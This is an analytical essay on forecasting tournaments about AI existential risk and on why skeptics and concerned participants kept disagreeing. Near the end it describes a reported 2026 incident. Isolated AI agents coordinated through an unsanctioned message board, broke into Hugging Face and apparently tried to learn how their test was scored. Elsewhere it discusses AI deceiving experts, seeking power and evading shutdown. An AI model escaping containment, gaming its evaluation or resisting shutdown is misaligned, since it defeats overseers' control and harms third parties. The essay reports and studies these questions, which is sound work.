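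A lack of effort probably contributed less to the stalemate than the participants thought. The people who stayed active didn't move much more than the others, and FRI's smaller 2023 project, which had moderated calls, didn't produce more agreement. People with different priors could also read the same five million words and reasonably continue to disagree, so bias isn't the only remaining explanation.

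### Subsidised markets and open tournaments

A sponsor can avoid the wait for 2100 by paying for forecasts on nearer questions and letting anyone take part. In a subsidised prediction market, the sponsor can pay each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast, this time judged against what happens. Each forecaster starts from the previous forecast, so the total bill depends only on the first and final forecasts and the outcome. If a market opens at 50% and the sponsor pays $1,000 for each point of a natural-log score, the bill can't exceed $693 ($1,000 × ln 2), however many people take part.

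Such a market still couldn't handle the question of human extinction. At 4% interest, a ticket that pays $100 in 2100 if humanity survives is worth only about $5 today, even to someone certain of survival, and a ticket that pays out on extinction is worth nothing because nobody would be left to collect.

Public tournaments usually give prizes only to the top-ranked forecasters. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) points out that people then care about beating the others, not about getting the best expected score. Suppose 100 people all think an event has a 20% chance, and 99 of them say so. If the last one reports 0%, they have an 80% chance of beating everyone else. The more people a prize attracts, the more tempting this becomes, and the less the winning forecasts reveal about what anyone believes.

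The two sides also have to give different answers to the short-run questions. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters answered many of these questions similarly, and FRI concluded that at least some of them had failed as early warnings. A market on those questions could attract a lot of money and produce very accurate forecasts without affecting the dispute.

A subsidy also does not necessarily attract the people who disagree. In the 2022 tournament, the money mainly retained people who were already forecasters. According to one reader of FRI's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. An optional question about how much computing power AI experiments would use drew forecasts from 33 superforecasters, five experts in other fields and only two AI experts, although AI experts should have had an advantage on it. Superforecasters enjoy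 forecasting and gain status from doing it well, while a busy AI researcher gains little from a good score.

FRI has since tried choosing its forecasters more deliberately. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which published its first results in November 2025, regularly surveys several hundred AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters. The panel includes many more of the people whose views are in dispute and can record whether their forecasts change as AI develops, but the survey doesn't require them to spend time with someone who thinks they are wrong.

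## Eight weeks of paid argument about AI risk

The superforecasters and experts in FRI's 2022 tournament failed to agree about AI risk, and readers offered two explanations. Some suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for AI risk, and others that the experts had spent too much time with people who already accepted it. So FRI paid a smaller group to spend April and May 2023 engaging with people who disagreed with them about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues released their report in March 2024, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

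### What the participants did

Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All eleven had taken part in the 2022 tournament, and FRI picked them partly because they explained their forecasts well and got on with other people. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. FRI gave everyone an alias, from A to K for the skeptics and from P to Z for the concerned.

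FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most FRI would pay for. The median concerned participant worked 31, not far above the minimum of 24. If those medians are close to the averages, participants worked about 1,200 hours in total.

To prepare, the skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists from the AI company DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

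Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Between calls they argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when people became combative. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned 33 of them into forecasting questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. FRI also asked them to spend about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

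### How far they moved

The median forecast fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and barely moved among skeptics. This narrowed the gap between the two medians by about a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 8% in log-odds.

The fall in the concerned group's average forecast overstates what the arguments achieved, because roughly three-quarters of it came from three participants who credited the growing political attention to AI. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. The three described falls from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%, a total of 38 percentage points. The average for all eleven concerned participants fell from 28.4% to 23.8%, which is about 51 points across the group.

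Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which didn't necessarily meet FRI's definition of such a catastrophe. The last gave no reason. Only the first clearly became less worried because of something they learned about the dispute.

Fifteen of the 22 participants (68%) changed their forecast for some reason other than a typo, while 34% of scientists reported some change of belief to Isch and colleagues. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because FRI recorded probabilities, which show changes too small for most people to mention when asked whether they have changed their minds.

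### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap. The two sides might not have understood each other, or they might have disagreed about what would happen by 2030, about what would happen in the longer run, or about matters well beyond AI.

Misunderstanding seems unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, because the two sides listed largely the same arguments in the final survey. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group. Of the eleven concerned participants, six were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied.

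But the lists didn't match completely, as Alex Lawsen noticed in a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, a summary that the Forecasting Research Institute, Jhrosenberg and colleagues (2024) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive and several of them seemed unlikely. They more often credited the other side with the argument that people should prepare for terrible outcomes even if they are improbable. Someone who puts the risk at 25% doesn't need that argument. So the skeptics could list most of the reasons for concern and still miss why the other group thought the danger was likely.

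### What would change their minds by 2030

When FRI told the two sides to assume that some event had happened, their forecasts mostly still differed. This suggests that their disagreement wasn't mainly about the next few years. The table shows how some of the questions scored for the median member of each group, as a percentage of the maximum.

| What happens by 2030 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
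| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 0% | 2.04% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
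| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 | 0% | 0% |
| The US government requires tests of AI systems before release | 0% | 0% |

These are medians, and individuals often had a better question of their own. If questions are ranked by raw value of information, the two groups' best questions don't overlap, as Rosenberg and colleagues say, except that both groups cared whether their own peers changed their minds. But the question about AI copying itself is among the top five for both groups when questions are ranked by percent of maximum, as in the table.

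Economic growth scored zero because at least half of each group wouldn't have changed their forecast. Some participants saw no clear connection between growth and catastrophe, and others pointed out that the American economy had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s without advanced AI.

FRI also asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%, and every skeptic gave it a lower chance than every concerned participant did. It was the concerned group's best question, at 8.93% of the maximum. But ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. A concerned participant called Stella took it as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, while others took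 it as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. So people who disagree about whether AI will cause explosive growth may still disagree about the danger if it happens.

Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the best one for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. For the skeptics, those people were superforecasters, and for the concerned, they were researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mostly assuming that new evidence must have appeared if people they trusted changed their minds, rather than promising to follow their friends.

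This trust didn't extend to the other side. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't have changed their forecasts. One of them, Gus, said that if these researchers weren't convincing now, his response would depend on why they had changed their minds. For the median pair on this question, the answer would be expected to widen the gap between their forecasts by about 10%. A funder could learn from these answers whose opinion each group respects, but would still have to find out what might change those people's minds.

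### The best question for reducing disagreement

The question most likely to bring opponents together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a controlled setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. FRI asked two versions of the question, and one or the other was expected to reduce disagreement the most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

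FRI ranked the 121 pairs by how much the question would narrow the gap between their two members. Its headline result comes from one pair in the middle of that ranking, Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% |
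| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael start 22.7 percentage points apart. The gap would grow to about 30 points if testers found the abilities and shrink to about 19 if they didn't. FRI combines their probabilities into a 22% chance that testers will find the abilities, and calculates that the gap would shrink by 5.35% on average.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48. They appear to have taken 5.35% off the percentage-point gap, but they calculated that figure on a scale that also accounts for log-odds. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

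Nearly all of the change would be in Yael's forecast. Weighted by the odds Yael gives each outcome, Yael's two possible forecasts average 22.9%, so Yael doesn't expect the gap in percentage points to shrink. Blake expects it to shrink by the date the question resolves, because Blake thinks testers will probably find nothing and that Yael will then be less worried. The question is therefore unlikely to produce a compromise.

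A positive result would also raise the median skeptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but the median skeptic saw only a 1% chance of such a result. Some concerned participants would become more worried, because dangerous AI would have arrived sooner than they expected. Others would be reassured that the tests were good enough to catch it.

### Whether people knew what would change their minds

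Concerned participants often said that particular government policies would hardly affect their forecasts. But when governments began to pay attention to AI, three concerned participants lowered their forecasts because of it, one of them by half. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this seems inconsistent, and that hardly any research has tested whether people can predict how their own views will change.

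People's answers also depended on how long they spent thinking. FRI asked how likely a catastrophe would be if, by 2030, there had been two events in which AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on this question, assuming the events happened raised their median forecast to 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, lower than their forecast without the assumption. Individual answers to the hour-long version ranged from 6% to 90%.

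One possible reason is that people imagined different scenarios, since such disasters might show that AI was out of control or frighten governments into controlling it. A ranking of cruxes is only as reliable as these conditional forecasts, and FRI also found that many of the questions were too close to rank reliably with so few participants.

### Catastrophe this century or in the next thousand years

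The two groups agreed more about the distant future. At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: human extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
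| Any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The skeptics' first three figures add up to more than 30% because FRI took the median for each period separately.

The similar totals suggest that many skeptics thought AI was dangerous but would develop slowly. The median skeptic gave 2450 as the year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median concerned participant gave 2045. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never". James, one of the skeptics, said he would see the risk very differently if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

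This agreement may mean less than it seems. Nobody has a record of forecasting the year 2700, and 30% and 40% may both just reflect that a thousand years is a long time. The wider set of outcomes also obscures the sharpest disagreement, which was over whether AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100. The median concerned participant put the chance at 12%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.02%. The medians were still far apart, at 32% and 1%, when FRI asked about the less extreme outcome of AI killing more than 60% of people within five years.

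Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median skeptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%). But the skeptics expected the last few tasks to take much longer, as they had with self-driving cars, and thought AI would need capable robots to gain power in the physical world. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI but not use it widely, because of its cost or a decision to hold back, while the concerned group gave this a 4% chance. Concerned participants replied that AI could speed up its own development, and could bribe or blackmail people to act for it instead of waiting for robots.

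Much of the remaining argument was about what a powerful AI would want. Skeptics pointed out that it could have many different goals, few of which would require killing everyone. Blake asked who in their right mind would try to eradicate every cockroach on Earth. Concerned participants answered that an AI wouldn't need to hate people. Whatever it wanted, it would probably benefit from having more energy and materials and from making sure nobody could switch it off. The idea that very different goals lead to the same dangerous intermediate steps is called instrumental convergence.

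The skeptics accepted that this could happen but wanted to see it happen before treating it as likely. They added that deception and violence have serious drawbacks, and that an AI trained on human writing might learn human values. Stella replied that an AI could imitate people well in training without thinking as they do, and then behave differently in a new situation. Stella also thought that someone would eventually build an AI with an unlimited goal, and that AI systems made safe by limiting what they could do could not stop it.

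### What needs explaining, survival or extinction

Teshi, a concerned participant, said the two groups estimated the risk differently. Skeptics tended to list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants tended to list the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive.

If a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, and each has a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.16%. If avoiding a catastrophe requires four things to go right, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 34%. Neither calculation uses an extreme probability for any step, so two people could argue about the steps for weeks without noticing that they had set up the problem differently.

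Rosenberg and colleagues link this to a broader difference in worldview. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics found it extraordinary that humanity might die out soon, while the concerned group found it extraordinary that humanity might survive alongside something much more intelligent. The skeptics also placed less trust in long theoretical arguments.

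In a comment on the summary by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and colleagues, David Mathers asked whether the concerned group trusted such arguments on every subject or only on AI. If they trusted them only on AI, they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. FRI agreed that this was worth studying but hadn't asked participants about other subjects.

Ted Sanders, a forecaster who had also entered Open Philanthropy's contest, suggested that the difference came from the positions themselves. People predicting a break with history had to explain why it would occur, while skeptics could point out that nothing like it had happened before. Mathers thought this explanation was probably right but that it didn't help the concerned group's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He took the group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting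 records as a strong sign that its argument was too weak to be an exception.

The way FRI chose the skeptics weakens that inference. It picked them for their low forecasts as well as their records, which excluded any superforecaster the arguments had already persuaded. The skeptics kept their views after a median of 80 hours' work, which is still some evidence, but it doesn't show how a typical superforecaster would have responded.

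### How much the design can show

With eleven people on each side, one or two unusual participants could change which questions ranked highest. FRI kept the groups small so that it could give people more support, and chose participants who would be good at explaining their views. This was a sensible way to learn what thoughtful people on each side believed, but a poor way to estimate how far experts in general would move. Without a comparison group, FRI also couldn't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the spring's news.

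The skeptics prepared by reading the case for AI risk and questioning people who worked on the subject. FRI describes no similar programme for the concerned group, who also spent less than half as long on the project. FRI mainly wanted to test the complaint that superforecasters hadn't properly engaged with the case for concern. The project did that fairly well, but it did less to test the complaint that the experts hadn't spent enough time with good counterarguments.

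Open Philanthropy, which had a stake in the answer, paid for the project and helped choose the concerned participants and the skeptics' reading. Its staff also commented on the report. This involvement could have biased the project towards persuading skeptics, but the larger movement in percentage points was away from the funder's view.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the definition of catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes that an AI takeover might cause. It left out, for example, a takeover in which people stayed alive in a fast-growing economy but had no say over the future.

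Josh Rosenberg replied that FRI had started with a broader definition but had struggled to write clear rules for judging whether humanity had lost its long-term potential. Advisers who were worried about AI thought the narrower version would capture enough of the risk. Rosenberg also pointed to the question about 60% of people dying, where the gap between the groups had remained large. The groups therefore disagreed about mass death as well as extinction, but his reply doesn't address Greenblatt's peaceful takeovers, which could happen with hardly any deaths.

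Greenblatt also criticised the question behind the dates of 2045 and 2450. He argued that AI might become the main force shaping the future because people had chosen to rely on good AI advisers or had gradually merged with machines. Rosenberg agreed that the wording was highly imperfect and said he wished FRI had asked directly about superintelligent AI. The 405-year gap probably reflects different expectations about AI's power, but some of it may come from people imagining different futures.

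### Finding the disagreement without the participants

Analysing what people have already said in public is a cheaper way to map the dispute. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used AI models to study transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include many prominent people in AI. A revised version from September 2026 covers nearly 500 episodes.

Two AI models separately broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third combined their results. The models also added premises that a guest seemed to rely on but hadn't stated. They labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. They then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the guests settled their other differences.

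For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI would improve gradually and that good AI systems would help to stop bad ones. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligent AI is uncontrollable, argued that it would have to stay free of errors forever, because humanity would get no second chance. According to the models' analysis, the disagreement came from different views on how gradually AI would improve, whether people could recover from its failures, and whether past success in countering new dangers was relevant to a disaster nobody could undo.

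Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk and judged that 82% of the pairs had incompatible conclusions. The table shows what those pairs disagreed about and how often each kind of premise came up.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
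| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The rest of the disagreements were about definitions. Guests talked a lot about current facts but disagreed mostly about what would happen and why. Koçak and colleagues sum up the dispute over existential risk as design versus emergence, meaning whether AI is a product its makers can control or a process that develops abilities and failures they can't foresee. FRI's participants had much the same argument about AI's goals and how well society would respond.

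The abstract of an earlier version of *Why They Disagree* reported no significant disagreement about moral values in the debate over existential risk, but in the revised figures, values account for about one in nine root disagreements. The method can find more value disagreements on other subjects. They made up about a third of disagreements in arguments about AI companions, though that sample was too small to show that the share was higher than expected.

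Koçak and colleagues cite FRI's project as independent support for their conclusion that the dispute isn't mainly moral. The support is weaker than it looks, because FRI asked for the probability of an event that almost everyone considers terrible. Two participants could have given identical forecasts while disagreeing completely about how much risk the benefits of AI justify.

The podcast analysis gives outsiders much of the same overview of the debate without asking 22 people to argue for two months. But it covers what guests said to an audience, which may not be what convinced them. It shows that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether AI will improve gradually, but not how much either would change his forecast if he turned out to be wrong on that point.

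## Whether events have moved people more than arguments did

Theoretical arguments had little effect on the skeptics in FRI's 2023 project, but many of the skeptics expected real demonstrations of dangerous AI to change their minds. AI has since done at least one thing that FRI asked both groups to imagine and has come close to doing others.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

One of FRI's ten-minute questions was whether, by 2030, AI would solve an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, an unsolved Millennium Prize problem, which carries a $1 million reward, or the Collatz conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, is on both lists. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of it found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic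 mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

Under FRI's wording, AI is responsible for a solution if people found the key pieces by prompting an AI system, and a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers decides whether they did. Alpöge guided the work, which the wording allows. The answer to FRI's question is almost certainly yes, about three years before the deadline.

The median skeptic had given this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant only 10%, so the skeptics did better on it. But it was a very weak crux. The median skeptic's forecast of an existential catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved one of these famous mathematics problems and 0.10% if it didn't. That difference is about as large as the change in the median skeptic's forecast over eight weeks of argument. The median concerned participant's forecast was 20% if AI solved one and 23.75% if it didn't,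 so a solution would, if anything, be slightly reassuring.

The main reason is that the two groups didn't disagree much about how clever AI would become. Both thought it would probably outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100. The skeptics gave a slightly higher chance than the concerned group (70% against 65%) that AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030. They doubted that AI would want to harm people, that it could kill everyone, and that society would fail to respond, and a proof about prime numbers has little bearing on those doubts.

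It is harder to explain why a solution would reassure the concerned group. Perhaps some of them thought an AI this good at mathematics could help make other AI systems safe, but Rosenberg and colleagues didn't collect detailed reasons for the ten-minute forecasts. The two medians may also come from different people, so a difference of less than four points may mean nothing.

We also can't work out exactly what the participants should believe now from these answers. FRI asked them to imagine a solution at any time before 2030, and one in 2026 is more surprising than one in 2029. Suppose a skeptic thought that a late solution would leave the risk at 0.1%, that an early one would raise it to 0.3%, and that a solution had a 90% chance of being late. Their forecast of the risk given a solution at any time before 2030 would be 0.12% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 0.3%), but now, after an early solution, it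 should be 0.3%.

### AI against superforecasters

FRI also asked whether, in 2030, an AI system would be more accurate than the median forecast of a team of ten superforecasters. The median skeptic gave this a 19% chance and the median concerned participant 33%. If it happened, the skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe would be 0.20%, compared with 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned participants' would be 26%, compared with 21%.

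In July 2026, FRI announced that several AI models were "now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters" on ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasting. Good Judgment disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial reason to object, but several of its objections are sound.

The superforecasters' scores come from one exercise in July 2024, in which they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The AI models have since answered different questions, and FRI uses a statistical adjustment to compare the two groups' scores. Good Judgment also complains that many questions depend on data series such as share prices or temperatures, which suit AI. Some models may also be copying prediction-market prices. When FRI showed GPT-4.5 these prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

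A forecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out another problem, which is that FRI tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one of them will eventually pass the superforecasters by chance.

The 2023 question avoids some of these problems, because the AI system and the team would have to answer the same 100 questions. Half of these would have long data series, so an AI system would deserve credit for being good with data. The other half would be on subjects such as a close mayoral race in a small town, where there may be no market price to copy. The AI system would also have to beat the team. "Statistically indistinguishable" only means that the test didn't detect a difference, which is more likely when the test is noisy. FRI's announcement therefore doesn't answer the 2023 question.

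AI may soon pass a fairer test, though. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* used results from the forecasting site Metaculus to estimate that the best specialised AI forecasters would score about 31 in July 2026, against 36 for top professionals. If AI kept gaining about 0.9 points a month, it would close the gap around the start of 2027. An AI system came third, behind two people, in Metaculus's spring tournament of about fifty questions.

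Good Judgment prefers a test by the Financial Times on decisions about American interest rates, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before a cut in September 2025, they put its chance at 100%, while the AI system dipped below 90%. But under the Brier score, a forecast of 90% for something that happens adds a penalty of only 0.01, while a forecast of 100% for something that doesn't happen adds a penalty of 1. A forecaster who is often certain can do well on a few questions and still be overconfident.

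The result could matter more to Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because they think people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Astral Codex Ten disagrees with them about AI in general but considers this a great test and expects a decisive answer within two years. If AI far outperforms the best human forecasters, it will be harder to argue that human ability is near the limit in other fields.

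### Demonstrations of danger

FRI's questions about harmful or uncontrolled AI are a better test than mathematics and forecasting, which are not what the skeptics meant by demonstrations of danger. The table shows each group's median forecasts.

| What happens by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of yes | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
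| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| A leading model shows that it can deceive human experts for a sustained period | 5% | 0.22% / 0.10% | 15% | 18% / 21.3% |
| Developers try to disable an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 30% | 30% / 17.8% |
| At least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks rely on AI, and a breach kills or injures 100 people | 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% | 21% / 21% |

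The first row supports what the skeptics said about themselves, since the finding would raise their median forecast tenfold and hardly change the concerned group's. The third row doesn't, because if developers had to disable a power-seeking AI system, the odds implied by the concerned group's median would roughly double, while the skeptics' would rise by about two-thirds.

An incident in July 2026 shows how much the wording of these questions matters. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

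This doesn't settle the first question. The answer is yes only if METR or a similar group concludes that leading models have all three abilities, in real conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. A model that can break into a company's computers may not be able to keep copies of itself running while people try to shut them down.

The incident fits the third question better, because FRI's list of power-seeking behaviour includes autonomous hacking by an AI system. But that question also requires the developers to try to disable or destroy the system, and it's unclear from the wording whether stopping the agents would be enough or whether OpenAI would have to withdraw the model behind them. The second question requires sustained deception of human experts, and using an unsanctioned message board may not count.

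The cyberattack question can't be answered yes before the end of 2029, because it depends on a ranking of all attacks before 2030. The answer would also barely change the median participant's forecast in each group.

Even a clear finding from METR might not have the effect the skeptics predicted. Two of them, Gus and Kim, said it would raise their forecasts from 0.5% and 0.02%, respectively, to 5%. Kim was frightened by the idea of a hidden "AGI virus", but wanted to know whether the result was real or whether a model had merely passed some researchers' toy threshold. James pointed out that a model might only barely have the three abilities. Eve thought safety organisations had powerful incentives to announce such a finding. Blake said a test might push a model into the behaviour, and gave a much lower chance that a model would do it unprompted in the real world.

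These doubts are reasonable, but a skeptic could also use them as excuses not to change their mind after almost any finding. Kahneman noticed that theorists make such excuses only after seeing the result. FRI has at least recorded some of the skeptics' doubts in advance, so researchers could design a future test to address them. Most of those doubts would be resolved if a model copied itself unprompted and survived a serious attempt to remove it.

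### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) larger tournament in 2022 offers a broader test, because many of its short-run questions now have answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores 38 that FRI staff could settle by mid-2025.

Both superforecasters and experts expected slower AI progress than occurred. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a set of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

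| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected AI to win the olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert in 2030.

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios together would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the results were independent. But rapid progress in the same kind of AI model produced all four, so together they may be worth little more than one or two independent results.

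On climate technology, the superforecasters' caution made their forecasts more accurate than the experts'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster change in both fields but were closer to the truth only in AI, so a better understanding of technology in general doesn't explain their accuracy there.

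Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts did better than two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both methods. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but that still didn't beat extending the trend.

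FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of any of the long-run risks. This result doesn't support the idea that better forecasters worry either more or less about AI. The test is imprecise, though, because a forecaster could score well by being right about hydrogen and nuclear weapons while being badly wrong about AI.

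More results will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Who has changed their mind

FRI doesn't appear to have asked the 22 participants from 2023 for new forecasts since the project ended, so nobody can say how the Riemann proof or the Hugging Face attack affected their credences. The best evidence about their views is still the reasons they gave during the project.

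Events affected some skeptics as well as the three concerned participants who lowered their forecasts because politicians were paying attention. One skeptic raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.2%, partly after learning how worried some of AI's developers were, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Another lowered theirs to 2%, partly because likely restrictions on open-source AI would slow the technology.

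A third skeptic changed their forecast after considering how future events might affect it. They had started at one in a hundred million. During a call, they guessed that there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that the change would almost certainly be upwards. They then realised that their forecast must already be too low, and raised it tenfold. This is an example of the expected-update rule, and it took only one good question. The skeptic later raised the forecast tenfold again, but admitted that there was very little logic behind the second increase.

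FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can track such changes more reliably because it surveys people repeatedly. In its fifth wave, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected progress to come later than the experts did, at least on the mathematics olympiad, so they may have learned from being wrong.

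They haven't necessarily become more worried. Good Judgment reports that many of those who expected an early win for AI also argued that it wouldn't mean much, because of how FRI had designed the test. Someone can accept that AI is improving faster than they thought and also decide that the improvement matters less. A survey limited to dates would not show the second change.

Public revisions by individuals have a similar limitation. Kokotajlo has changed his forecast date for advanced AI in response to events, but that isn't the same as changing his probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith raised his probability of catastrophe, but it isn't clear that events were the reason.

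Astral Codex Ten gives a frank account of its author not changing his mind. He had just praised AI forecasters and predicted that other people would be too stubborn to trust them. He then asked two of them how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI down, enforced by data centre inspections. They gave 1% and 2.2%. People who share his concerns about AI had put a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at. He may be right, since they have little track record on unprecedented events, but he noticed that he had rejected their advice the first time it seriously challenged his worldview.

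FRI could find out fairly cheaply whether the skeptics have changed their minds. Their strongest crux was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more, and FRI could ask those superforecasters now.

### Should a mistake about AI progress change a forecast of catastrophe?

Several of the skeptics' arguments depended on having plenty of time. The median skeptic gave FRI's wider set of bad outcomes a 7.6% chance before 2100 and a 12% chance in the century after. If AI is developing faster than the skeptics expected, some of that later risk should be counted before 2100. Moving half of the 12% forward would raise the pre-2100 figure from 7.6% to 13.6%.

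The mistake may also reflect how the skeptics reason. They tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, and people who expected slow change made bad predictions about AI. If the assumption fails for AI's abilities, it may be a poor guide to AI's dangers too.

Skeptics can reply that they can be wrong about how fast AI advances without being wrong about how dangerous it is. Judging by FRI's survey after the 2022 tournament, even learning for certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 would raise the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk only about fourfold, and a gold medal in mathematics is much weaker evidence than that.

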